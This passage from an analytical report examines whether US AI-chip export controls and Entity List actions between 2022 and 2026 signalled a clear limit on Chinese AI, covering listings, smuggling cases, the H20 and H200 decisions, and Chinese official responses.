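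The academy was an awkward target if listings were meant to encourage restraint at Chinese laboratories. In March 2024 it had helped host a meeting in Beijing where Chinese and Western scientists proposed red lines for AI, including a ban on systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. BIS may have had good evidence that the academy did defence work, which hosting a safety meeting does not excuse. But other laboratories could see that taking part in international AI safety discussions had not protected the academy from being listed.

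In the same rule BIS listed six subsidiaries of Inspur, a leading Chinese cloud-computing and server company, for helping to develop supercomputers for military use. It set a policy of denial for them, stricter than the presumption of denial it applied to Zhipu and the academy, and again described no steps towards removal. BIS had listed the parent company in 2023 but not the subsidiaries, and American chip companies had kept selling to them, according to Sinocism. In September 2025 BIS tried to close this gap for all listed companies with a rule on majority-owned affiliates, which it has since suspended.

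### DeepSeek and Alibaba

In 2025, a US interagency committee approved blacklisting DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies. The administration then held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026). A State Department official had accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence services and of trying to obtain restricted chips through shell companies. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) dates the start of the pause in Entity List additions to October 2025, the month of the trade truce.

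The delay weakens the idea that listings show where a limit lies. If the committee was right, DeepSeek had done what BIS punishes but kept its access to uncontrolled American technology because of the state of trade relations. Nobody had officially told DeepSeek that it was close to a listing, so it could not respond by changing its conduct.

On 23 November 2026, BIS listed Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, the Chinese technology company behind the Qwen models. It also listed Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented out computing power, and five of Megaspeed's affiliates. Apex was the closest BIS came to listing a major AI developer in that action. According to Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links*, Apex may have been the first Alibaba unit that Washington had listed.

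BIS based the listings on a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips to unauthorised users, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). This reason had nothing to do with Alibaba's models, and BIS did not claim that any of the entities had diverted a chip. Alibaba said that Apex never had, and promised to use "all legal avenues" against the listing, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*. Apex had a financial link to Megaspeed, one of whose Malaysian subsidiaries had pledged equipment to Apex in 2024 as security for a contract. That link does not settle whether any chips were diverted, but the listings gave other Chinese companies a clear enough warning to be careful about who supplies their overseas computing.

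### Penalties and smuggling cases

If the United States punished nobody for ignoring the list, Chinese officials would have little reason to take it seriously. American suppliers have received the largest penalties. In April 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling Huawei more than 7.4 million drives, worth about $1.1 billion, in breach of the 2020 restrictions. It was the largest stand-alone penalty BIS had imposed up to then, and more than twice what the agency estimated Seagate had earned from the sales.

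In July 2025 Cadence, which makes chip-design software, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to the National University of Defense Technology between 2015 and 2021. This is the same blacklisted university that had obtained Intel processors through shell companies.

Both cases show that the US government will punish American companies to keep technology from particular Chinese buyers, even if it loses some goodwill at home. They show less about what it would do to China. Huawei and the university paid none of the penalties, which came well after the goods had arrived.

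Prosecutors have also charged people with smuggling AI chips. In a joint statement with the Commerce Department on 17 November 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) counted seventeen defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, with alleged smuggling worth billions of dollars. In one case, announced in December 2025, a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. On the day the case was announced, Trump said he would allow H200 sales to China.

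The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. At about $30,000 each, 140,000 chips would be worth $4.2 billion. The Houston case would account for about 5,300 chips at that price, or 4 percent of the central estimate for 2024. The six investigations together may involve a much larger share, since prosecutors allege billions of dollars' worth, but those charges cover more than one year and include complete servers as well as chips. Prosecutors are evidently catching some large operations, but nobody outside the smuggling networks knows how many they miss.

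The joint statement also claimed an eighteen-fold increase in export-control penalties compared with the Biden administration, without explaining the calculation. Seagate alone paid $300 million under Biden, so eighteen times the Biden total would be more than $5.4 billion. The figure is probably based on something narrower than total penalties, and it is poor evidence of resolve until the government explains it.

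### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed is a better test of resolve because the government had to decide how hard to press a company central to the trade in rented computing power. According to the Justice Department, Commerce began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. BIS listed Megaspeed seventeen months after the inspection. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

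The delay could be innocent, since investigators sometimes avoid alerting a suspect and Nvidia had already cut off its sales. But the listing came while the administration was under heavy pressure at home. Senator Maria Cantwell accused Commerce of delaying restrictions despite repeated warnings, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Another senator proposed a bill to force a decision within 30 days, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed Commerce, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. BIS released the listing hours after Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang, who had resigned in a scandal over his relationship with Alice Huang.

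The Megaspeed listing's strength was also in dispute. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, pointed out that BIS had left out the designation that normally extends such listings to more foreign-made goods. He argued that the listing therefore barely affected Megaspeed's access to Nvidia's Taiwanese-made chips. BIS replied that any export of advanced AI chips to Megaspeed was now unlawful. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* noted that a separate worldwide rule already covers advanced chips, so BIS was probably right about those, though less powerful ones might still get through. To judge how severe the penalty was, a reader in Beijing would have had to follow a technical argument among American specialists.

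### Military ties or capability?

One fairly firm lesson for Chinese laboratories from these cases is to avoid smuggled chips and shell companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has repeatedly named that conduct, including in the evasion penalties described in its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It has also rewarded a promise to improve export compliance, lifting restrictions on the Chinese organisation that made it in November 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Lifted for Chinese Entities*.

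It is harder to tell whether building a better model makes a listing more likely. BIS's stated grounds suggest that military ties are the deciding factor, since it accused SMIC, Zhipu, the Beijing Academy and the Inspur units of helping China's armed forces. If BIS were listing laboratories by ability, it would be expected to start with the strongest. But it listed Zhipu and not DeepSeek, despite DeepSeek's V3 model, and it did not list Alibaba itself, despite Alibaba's Qwen models.

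However, BIS has sometimes treated technical progress as almost enough evidence of a military threat. It described Zhipu's research itself as the company's contribution to military modernisation. In March 2025 it listed four companies for helping to build China's exascale supercomputers, which perform a billion billion calculations a second, though it also tied that work to military users. It announced that month's listings under the title *Commerce Further Restricts China's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025). In September 2025, BIS's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) listed the chip designer Fudan Microelectronics partly for taking part in China's advanced computing sector.

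The two views are compatible if military connections worry Washington more when a laboratory is more capable. Washington may then list a strong laboratory over a slight connection but leave a weak one with an army contract unlisted. This fits the listings better than either view alone, but it gives a Chinese laboratory little guidance, because BIS has never published how much military contact it accepts at each level of capability. Military-civil fusion also gives American officials grounds to suspect a connection that the laboratory does not think it has.

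## Did Washington's words and later conduct support the message?

BIS has to write its rules in terms of chip speeds and licence policies. Political leaders were freer to explain the purpose of the controls, so a Chinese official who could not find a limit on AI in the regulations might look for one in their speeches. Under President Biden, some leaders described the controls as a narrow ban on helping China's military, while others described them as a general ban on helping China with AI. Under President Trump, leaders also began to treat the chips as goods with a price.

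### From two generations ahead to the largest possible lead

Jake Sullivan, Biden's National Security Advisor, stated the broadest aim three weeks before BIS issued the first rules. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies Project*, Sullivan (2022) argued that the United States had to abandon the "sliding scale" approach it had followed for years, under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in certain key technologies. He said the country now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips.

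Under a sliding scale, a Chinese company can expect to buy an American chip once newer ones have overtaken it. If Washington wants the largest possible lead, China cannot satisfy it by stopping at any particular point. Sullivan did not name China when he spoke of the lead. But he went on to praise the technology restrictions on Russia, which he said had forced it to use dishwasher chips in military equipment. He concluded that export controls could be a "new strategic asset" for imposing costs on adversaries.

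On 12 October 2022, five days after BIS issued the rules, Sullivan defended them in more modest terms. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on the Biden-Harris Administration's National Security Strategy*, Sullivan (2022) said the administration was putting into practice "small yard, high fence", a phrase already familiar among policy analysts for restricting only a few technologies but restricting them tightly. He called the restrictions "carefully tailored" and said that China used the technologies for weapons of mass destruction, hypersonic missiles, autonomous systems and mass surveillance.

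Apart from surveillance, those are military reasons, and they suggest a limit on what China's armed forces may have. However, Sullivan also put "chokepoints for foundational technologies" inside the yard. The same chip can train a model that guides a missile or one that translates text, so restricting advanced chips also shuts out most civilian AI developers. The yard therefore covered few technologies but affected many people who needed them.

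### Denying a blockade

Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen gave the clearest statement of the narrow view in April 2023, at Johns Hopkins University. She said the administration's national security measures were meant to keep certain technologies from China's military and security apparatus, not to "stifle China's economic and technological modernization" or win a competitive economic advantage (*Remarks by Secretary of the Treasury Janet L. Yellen*). A week later, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan repeated the "small yard" formula and denied that the United States was imposing a "technology blockade" (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*, 2023).

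These denials are hard to reconcile with the speech of September 2022. Sullivan had spoken at length about investing in American research, which can enlarge a country's lead by speeding its own progress, but export controls enlarge a lead only by slowing the other side. Yellen answered that the measures might have economic effects but that only security concerns motivated them. She may have been sincere, but to a Chinese AI company that could no longer buy an A100, it made little practical difference whether Washington intended those effects or only accepted them.

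Yellen also promised that the measures would be narrow and easy to understand, and that Washington would explain its reasoning to other governments to reduce the risk of "unintended escalation". She added that officials must be able to adapt the measures readily when circumstances changed. BIS adapted them six months later by replacing its test for chips.

In the same speech, Yellen gave Beijing a red line on Russia when she said that China must not provide Russia with material support or help it to evade sanctions, and that "the consequences of any violations would be severe". She was addressing the Chinese government directly, about something it could choose not to do. On AI, she named no level of ability that Chinese developers must not reach and no penalty for reaching it. The Biden administration evidently knew how to state a red line, so it is less likely that it meant the chip controls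 as one without saying so.

### Raimondo's warning to Nvidia

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo came closest to describing a general cap. "We cannot let China get these chips. Period," she told a defence conference in California in December 2023 (Martin 2023, *'We cannot let China get these chips'*). She then warned Nvidia that if it redesigned a chip to fit under a threshold and the chip still enabled Chinese buyers "to do AI", she would control its export "the very next day". Fierce Sensors' *Raimondo calls out Nvidia, others that sell AI chips to China* quotes her describing the national security goal as "no AI special sauce".

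Raimondo's test was whether a chip was useful for AI, regardless of who would use it or whether the work was military. Taken literally, this test would have barred the export of any useful AI chip to China. The rules her department had issued two months earlier were narrower and still allowed some AI chip exports.

Her audience was also mainly American. She acknowledged that chip executives in the room had been "a little cranky" with her over lost revenue, but said national security mattered more. She also asked Congress for more money for BIS, whose $200 million budget she compared to the cost of a few fighter jets. Seeking funds and scolding the industry both gave her reasons to sound absolute.

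Washington's later conduct did not match the warning. By the time she spoke, Nvidia had already designed three more chips for China in response to the October 2023 rules. One of them was the H20, which BIS did not restrict until April 2025, sixteen months after the speech and under a different president. A reader in Beijing who took "the very next day" literally would have been wrong about the H20 for those sixteen months.

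### What Sullivan said later

Sullivan's later explanations put more weight on AI itself. In an October 2024 speech to students at the National War College about the government's first strategy for AI in national security, he compared AI with earlier technological leaps, including electrification and nuclear weapons, and said its technical frontier was moving faster (Sullivan, 2024, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*). After leaving office, he said that he had taken the prospect of transformative AI very seriously as National Security Advisor, and that governments had to make strategic decisions on the basis that it might arrive soon.

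These accounts fit the goal of "as large of a lead as possible" better than a goal of blocking specific weapons. If officials thought AI might soon transform every field, they had reason to slow Chinese AI in general, since they could not know which uses would matter. But hindsight may have shaped these accounts. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, almost eight weeks after the first rules, and officials looking back from 2024 or later know how important AI became. The speeches of autumn 2022 treat AI as one of several computing technologies.

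### The H20: stopped in April, released in July

The Trump administration at first seemed to carry out Raimondo's threat. In April 2025 it required Nvidia to get a licence to sell the H20 to China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. But in July, Nvidia announced that the government had assured the company it would grant licences.

Officials explained the reversal as part of a trade negotiation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 restriction a "negotiating chip" that the United States had used in talks with China in Geneva and London. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the renewed sales to an agreement on magnets made from rare earths, metals whose supply China dominates. The administration had handled chip-design software the same way. In May it told the leading suppliers to stop selling to China without a licence, and in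 early July it withdrew the demand as the two governments carried out their deal on rare earths.

Lutnick also said on television that the United States would not sell China its best, second-best or even third-best chips. It could sell the fourth best, because Washington wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. This brought back the sliding scale that Sullivan had abandoned in 2022. Lutnick wanted Chinese companies to have enough American computing power to stay dependent on it, a purpose that no Biden official had claimed for the sales.

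In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the U.S. government 15 percent of their revenue from certain AI chips sold in China. Trump said he had first asked for 20 percent, and he called the H20 obsolete.

A payment to the US Treasury does not make a chip less useful to the Chinese military, so the H20 was as dangerous in August as it had been in April. If it was harmless, the government had imposed a multibillion-dollar loss on an American company over a harmless product. Officials may have learned in between that, for example, Huawei's competing chips were improving faster than they had thought, so that withholding the H20 achieved less, which would be a respectable argument for changing the policy. But Bessent and Lutnick explained the change in terms of trade, which gave Chinese negotiators good reason to expect that they could reverse other restrictions by withholding minerals.

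### The H200 decision

Before he met Xi in Busan in October 2025, Trump said he might discuss Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips that includes the B200. Afterwards he said they had not discussed it. In early December he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 percent. He said he had informed Xi, who had responded positively, and that the deal did not include Blackwell or its successor, Rubin.

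The H200 was the best chip of the generation just before Blackwell, so Trump's approval of it went well beyond what Lutnick had described five months earlier. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to licensing data that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November 2026 and that HeadTopics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO as Open-Weight AI and Chip Export Rules* reports. That is more than six times the central estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024.

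The 900,000 chips also far exceed the amount at which the November 2026 rule applies. If all of them had been H200s, their combined processing performance would have been nearly 1,200 times the rule's threshold of 12 million TPP for rented computing power. The comparison is not quite fair, because BIS can also license rentals above that threshold. Still, within a year the same administration approved a very large amount of computing power for China and made a small fraction of that amount, rented in Malaysia, subject to worldwide regulation.

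The approvals are better evidence of what Washington was willing to allow than the number of chips delivered. Trump later said that Nvidia "didn't even sell that many", and by mid-November 2026 the company had stopped shipping licensed H200s because Beijing was restricting imports, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years* (2026).

### Two camps in Washington

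Some of the inconsistency came from a disagreement that Trump never settled. Business figures close to him, including Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, argue that the best way to keep China from becoming an AI power is to sell it high-end American chips, because Chinese companies will then have less incentive to make their own. China hawks in Congress and parts of the administration want to withhold the chips that power the leading models. HeadTopics' *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO Under Trump Pressure* describes both camps and adds that some feared tougher restrictions would provoke China into extending its limits on rare-earth exports.

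The two camps agree that the United States should stay ahead, but they disagree about whether to sell American chips to Chinese AI companies. Huang's camp welcomes these companies as customers and worries mainly about Chinese chipmakers, whereas the hawks worry about the AI companies. When Chinese laboratories bought H200s in 2026, some of Trump's advisers supported the purchases and others regarded them as a threat.

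### November 2026

In a statement attached to the November rule, BIS said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, The Vanguard USA reports. This was unusual, because BIS normally writes its own export rules. It could show that the White House considered rented computing power too important to leave to a regulatory agency, which would make the rule a more deliberate signal than its predecessors. It could also show that the White House no longer trusted Commerce. Lutnick was under criticism at the time because his department had not yet blacklisted Megaspeed, according to Singh in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. The law firm Katten repeated BIS's statement in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), so it reached the companies that had to comply, and Chinese officials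 almost certainly saw it too.

The timing was just as ambiguous. Huang had resigned days before, and *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule* (Combs, 2026) reported that Trump already thought the push for his return "isn't a bad idea".

The rule set worldwide licensing terms, added conditions for chip factories and gave five countries special treatment, so it is unlikely to have been written in a few days. BIS had also published guidance on Chinese companies' overseas chips in May. The scandal therefore probably affected the rule's timing more than its content, and Rush Doshi's explanation that domestic controversy produced the rule may be too strong.

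About two days after his administration tightened the controls, Fox News asked Trump about Blackwell at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. He said that in two or three years, "if I were here", he would tell Nvidia to go ahead with selling the chips to China, because it would have something better by then. The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future* reports that he described the chips sold so far as "semi-obsolete". He was in China when he told the country roughly when part of the controls would end.

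Trump's schedule is not very consistent. Nvidia announced the H200 in November 2023, and Trump released it to China about two years later. Nvidia announced Blackwell in March 2024, so a release in the period he named, November 2028 to November 2029, would come about 4.7 to 5.7 years after the announcement. China would wait longer for Blackwell than it did for the H200. But Trump also said that Blackwell would be obsolete in another year, and by the reasoning he applied to the H200, he could then release it much sooner. His term ends in January 2029, before most of that period.

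On 23 November Nvidia reinstated Huang. The company said it had acted after input from "senior levels" of the US government, according to The New Indian Express' *Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO after US government input* (2026). Trump told CNBC more bluntly that the board had decided "to do what we wanted to do", and that the administration had answered no when the board asked whether Huang posed a national security problem.

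Trump's motives may have had little to do with selling chips to China. People familiar with the matter said he and Vice President JD Vance intervened partly because they saw Huang as a protector of American open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The White House would not comment on that. Even so, Trump had rescued Huang, the best-known advocate of chip sales to China, on the day Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed.

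The rescue angered members of both parties. Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, called the affair "just the tip of the iceberg", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia fuels Washington fight over China's chip access* (2026). Aaron Friedberg, a specialist in international affairs at Princeton, predicted that pressure from Congress would lead to tighter restrictions.

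### Congress questions Huang

On 1 December, leaders of two House committees questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than eleven hours. Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee, accused him of "willful blindness", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified the next day, and lawmakers said he had contradicted Huang. Mast concluded that Nvidia had probably run its compliance like a video-game chip maker.

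The public hearing followed on 3 December. The Senate Banking Committee's notice for the hearing, *Protecting America's AI Advantage*, listed Huang as the only witness. He told senators that until recently he had not seen Nvidia's place in geopolitics clearly enough. He also acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, but denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators*.

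Senators directed much of their anger at their own government. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked why the government had let Huang put national security at risk for profit. The committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Huang told the committee that Trump had phoned him twice during his absence and that Vance had offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board.

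To Beijing, the hearings would have looked like strong evidence that hostility to chip sales was bipartisan and would outlast Trump. They would have offered little evidence of a limit on Chinese AI, because the senators asked how chips had reached China and who was to blame, and argued about whether Americans had broken US rules.

### Was the limit for sale?

The argument that the controls were negotiable rests on the events of 2025. Washington allowed sales of the H20 and chip design software to China while it was bargaining over minerals, and it allowed sales of the H200 in return for a share of the proceeds. Biden's officials had ruled out such trades. Yellen, for example, said that the United States would not compromise on its security concerns even when they conflicted with its economic interests.

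China eased its controls on rare earths in return for the H20 and the software. For the H200, the announced terms gave the Treasury a share of the sales, and Trump described no concession from Beijing. China could therefore conclude that its leverage over minerals had won some relief, but also that Nvidia's lobbying and the Treasury's share might bring more without any Chinese effort.

Washington did not ask China to restrain its AI in any of these deals, as the officials described them. It could have offered the H200 in exchange for a promise not to train models for certain military uses, or for inspections of large data centres. Beijing would then have known what conduct worried Washington and what China would gain by stopping. The administration instead traded the chips for magnets and revenue, which showed that it would relax the controls for reasons unrelated to Chinese AI.

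However, both Biden and Trump have kept the newest chips out of legal sale to China, and no trade deal has changed that. Biden's officials barred the A100 and H100. Nvidia lobbied for permission to sell Blackwell chips to China, but Trump never gave it. On 3 December 2026, Trump said that two forthcoming Nvidia chips would surpass Blackwell and that China should not have them, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Says Two Forthcoming Nvidia Chips Will Surpass Blackwell* (2026).

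Washington's refusal to allow sales of leading chips to China has changed less than the resulting gap in performance. The table compares the total processing performance (TPP) of the most powerful Nvidia chip that Chinese customers could legally buy with that of a leading chip then on sale to Americans.

| Period | Chip for China | Chip for American customers | China's chip as a share of TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
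| Early to October 2023 | H800 (15,832) | H100 (15,832) | 100% |
| 2024 | H20 (2,368) | H200 (15,832) | 15% |
| Second half of 2025 | H20 (2,368) | B200 (36,000) | 7% |
| 2026, with a licence | H200 (15,832) | B200 (36,000) | 44% |

The top row overstates China's position because the H800 had slower links than the H100, and the bottom row does too because later versions of Blackwell are faster than the B200. Even with those corrections, the gap in processing performance grew very wide and then shrank sharply. Officials could keep to the rule of "not the newest" while allowing China anything from a small fraction of an American chip's performance to nearly half of it.

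Withholding the newest chip also doesn't limit China's total computing power. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), 900,000 H200s equal about 396,000 B200s. A Chinese company using H200s would need more electricity and space and would have to connect more chips, but it could solve much of that by spending more.

Chinese developers may also have used the banned chips. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* that officials feared in June 2026 that Chinese companies had acquired Blackwell chips through subsidiaries abroad. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in a social media post in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Blackwells, but his post is far from proof. Singh reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote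 access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. The November rule is partly an admission that the ban had kept the newest chips out of China more effectively than it had kept Chinese companies from using them abroad.

The two readings are therefore compatible. US officials were willing to trade older chips but so far have kept back the best ones, and Beijing could reasonably expect both practices to continue. It could learn from them how far China's imported chips would lag behind those in the United States. As with the sliding scale, that gap depends on the president, the state of trade talks and Nvidia's product schedule.

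Congress may bar sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Warren have brought the AI Overwatch Act, which would impose the ban, into the final negotiations on the annual defence bill. Congress usually passes that bill in December. While the ban lasted, the president could not trade Blackwell chips for minerals or revenue. If it began at the end of 2026 and ran for the minimum period, it would expire in mid-2028, a few months before the earliest date on which Trump said he would allow the sales.

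## How did Chinese officials and scholars describe the controls?

In their main public statements since 2022, Chinese leaders have described the chip controls as an attempt to hold China back and have told Washington to lift them. They have not discussed how advanced Chinese AI could become before the United States objected. Xi has also called China's development a red line that Washington must not cross. Beijing presents the controls as a violation of that red line and rarely discusses whether Washington also meant to announce a limit of its own.

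### From muted protest to "containment"

Beijing at first did little about the October 2022 rules beyond denouncing "technological bullying," according to CSIS's *Assessing the New Semiconductor Export Controls*. BIS had issued the rules nine days before the Communist Party opened its 20th congress. *China Responds to Chip Export Controls*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, pointed out that nobody in China had an interest in dwelling on a setback to one of the party's main goals at that time. In his report to the congress, Xi referred several times to the need for self-reliance in science and technology.

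On 14 October Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, accused Washington of overstretching the concept of national security and abusing export controls to "wantonly hobble Chinese enterprises". She argued mostly that political curbs on trade would further weaken the world economy. The China Semiconductor Industry Association likewise complained about discriminatory trade policy and the uncertainty it created. Neither mentioned AI in the passages that ChinaTalk published. China also took the United States to the World Trade Organization over the rules, which fits a complaint about unfair trade better than a warning about AI.

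Xi made his best-known remark on American policy on 6 March 2023, when he told political advisers from the business world that Western countries led by the United States had carried out "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China (translation by Wong, Zhai and Areddy, 2023, *China’s Xi Jinping Takes Rare Direct Aim at U.S. in Speech*). Until then he had generally avoided criticising the United States directly in public.

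Xi was reviewing the five years since the 2017 party congress, according to China Daily's *习近平在看望参加政协会议的民建工商联界委员时强调 正确引导民营经济健康发展高质量发展* (2023), and did not mention chips or AI. Those years also included a tariff war and US measures against ZTE and Huawei. He listed the pandemic and a slowing economy among China's other difficulties, then asked capable private companies to do more for technological self-reliance. The remark helped him explain China's economic troubles to business people and encourage them. It is weak evidence of how he understood the chip rules, which were then five months old.

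Eight months later, Xi complained to President Biden at a summit near San Francisco. He said that export controls, investment screening and unilateral sanctions seriously hurt China's legitimate interests, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023). He argued that stifling China's technological progress was a way to contain the country and deprive its people of their right to development, and he asked for "tangible steps" to lift the sanctions. He also said that China had no plan to surpass or unseat the United States. This general statement made no promise about AI, but it suggests he thought the Americans feared being overtaken.

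In the same Chinese account, Biden replied that the United States did not seek to contain or suppress China's development. A red line needs an assurance, and the chip rules contain hardly any. Beijing recorded an American assurance here, but Biden had not made it conditional on Chinese AI staying below some level. Chinese officials could therefore treat every later control as a broken promise, whatever Chinese laboratories had been doing.

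In a phone call with Biden in April 2024, Xi phrased his complaint almost as a red line. He said that if Washington was "adamant on containing China's hi-tech development", China would not "sit back and watch", but that if Washington wanted to cooperate, China's door would stay open. Pekingnology's *President Xi Jinping Speaks with U.S. President Joe Biden on the Phone* prints the full text. Xi's warning included a forbidden act, a consequence and an assurance. All three were vague, but none of the American chip rules had combined them in a message to Beijing.

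### Four red lines

At his last meeting with Biden, in Lima on 16 November 2024, Xi named four "red lines" that must not be challenged: the Taiwan question, democracy and human rights, China's path and system, and China's right to development (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima*, 2024).

The sentence on red lines does not mention chips. The connection comes from *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), a briefing that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a few hours later. In it, a spokesperson listed Xi's words on the right to development under the heading of American suppression of China's trade and technology. Xi had also criticised "small yard, high fence", the phrase Biden's National Security Advisor used for the controls, as unworthy of a major country.

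The right to development covers much more than chips. When Foreign Minister Wang Yi explained it to Secretary of State Antony Blinken in April 2024, he asked the United States to revoke sanctions on Chinese companies, drop certain tariffs and stop accusing China of industrial overcapacity. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking China's "Four Red Lines" and Its Warning to Trump*, which quotes these demands, chip controls were probably China's main concern among them. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council, another American observer, said in November 2026 that export controls upset Beijing more than almost anything except perhaps Taiwan.

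When Xi first drew this line is uncertain. The ministry says he set out all four at his meeting with Biden in Bali in November 2022. If so, he listed development alongside Taiwan within six weeks of the first chip rules. But the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, described the formula as new in 2024 and thought Xi had apparently first used it in Lima, after Wang had used it with Blinken. The ministry had a motive to backdate the warning, because the US would look more at fault if it had been warned two years earlier.

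The Council on Foreign Relations thought Beijing knew that the incoming Trump administration would cross all four lines. It suggested that Beijing announced them anyway so that Washington would expect a sharp response, and to create a written record it could later use to blame the Americans for the tension. The red line on development did not stop BIS from restricting high-bandwidth memory sixteen days after the Lima meeting, but China backed it up by banning exports of some minerals to the United States in response.

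Xi's appeal to a right also made it hard to discuss what level of chip performance the US should allow. BIS can raise a threshold from 4,800 to 21,000 and call the result reasonable, but a government that considers advanced technology part of its people's right to development has no obvious level at which to stop objecting. In practice, China has bargained over particular chips, including the H20, but its leaders have kept that bargaining out of their statements of principle.

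### Barriers to AI

Chinese leaders do accept limits on AI in other settings. On 18 October 2023, at a forum in Beijing, Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of how China thinks the world should manage the technology. In it, China argues that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or political system. China also opposes disruption of the global AI supply chain and barriers that countries create through technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures.

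The initiative does not name the United States, but few readers can have missed the reference. BIS had tightened the chip controls the day before its release, but Chinese officials must have drafted the text earlier, so it is better understood as a response to the 2022 rules.

In the initiative, China also proposed restraints, calling for people to keep control of AI and for governments to test systems according to their risk. A year later in Lima, Xi and Biden affirmed that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Beijing will evidently accept a limit like this one, which covers a particular use of AI and binds both countries equally. The chip controls, by contrast, bind only one side and do not specify what conduct is forbidden.

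### November 2026

Chinese officials still used the same vocabulary when BIS restricted rented computing power. At a briefing on 17 November, a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about the new rule by its title, which refers to "American super intelligence technology". According to Xinhua, the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that Washington was suppressing China's "high-tech industries" and that the rule went against understandings between the two countries. He did not mention super intelligence or AI in the reported reply.

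MOFCOM's spokesperson was more specific about what might follow, calling for a return to consultation and threatening countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", as Global Times reported. Like Guo, the spokesperson accused Washington of departing from what the two presidents had agreed, a phrase that The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) describes as code for the trade truce.

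On 1 December MOFCOM finally described the purpose of the rule as suppressing China's AI development. The statement was part of its reply to a warning from three American departments about the risks of doing business in China, and it came in a long list of grievances. According to Global Times, the list also included more than twenty measures by the US telecoms regulator, sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets, and wider limits on American investment. A few days earlier, the White House had also announced new tariffs of 20 percent on Chinese goods, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*. Even the most explicit official statement about AI therefore presented the chip rule as part of a general campaign of pressure.

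The table sets out the main complaint in each of these texts and what its authors said about AI.

| Date | Speaker or text | Main complaint | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Foreign Ministry | Hobbling of Chinese companies | Not mentioned in the translated passage |
| March 2023 | Xi | Containment and suppression | Not mentioned |
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Barriers and coercive measures | Main subject, with no country accused |
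| November 2023 | Xi | Stifling of technological progress | A field for cooperation |
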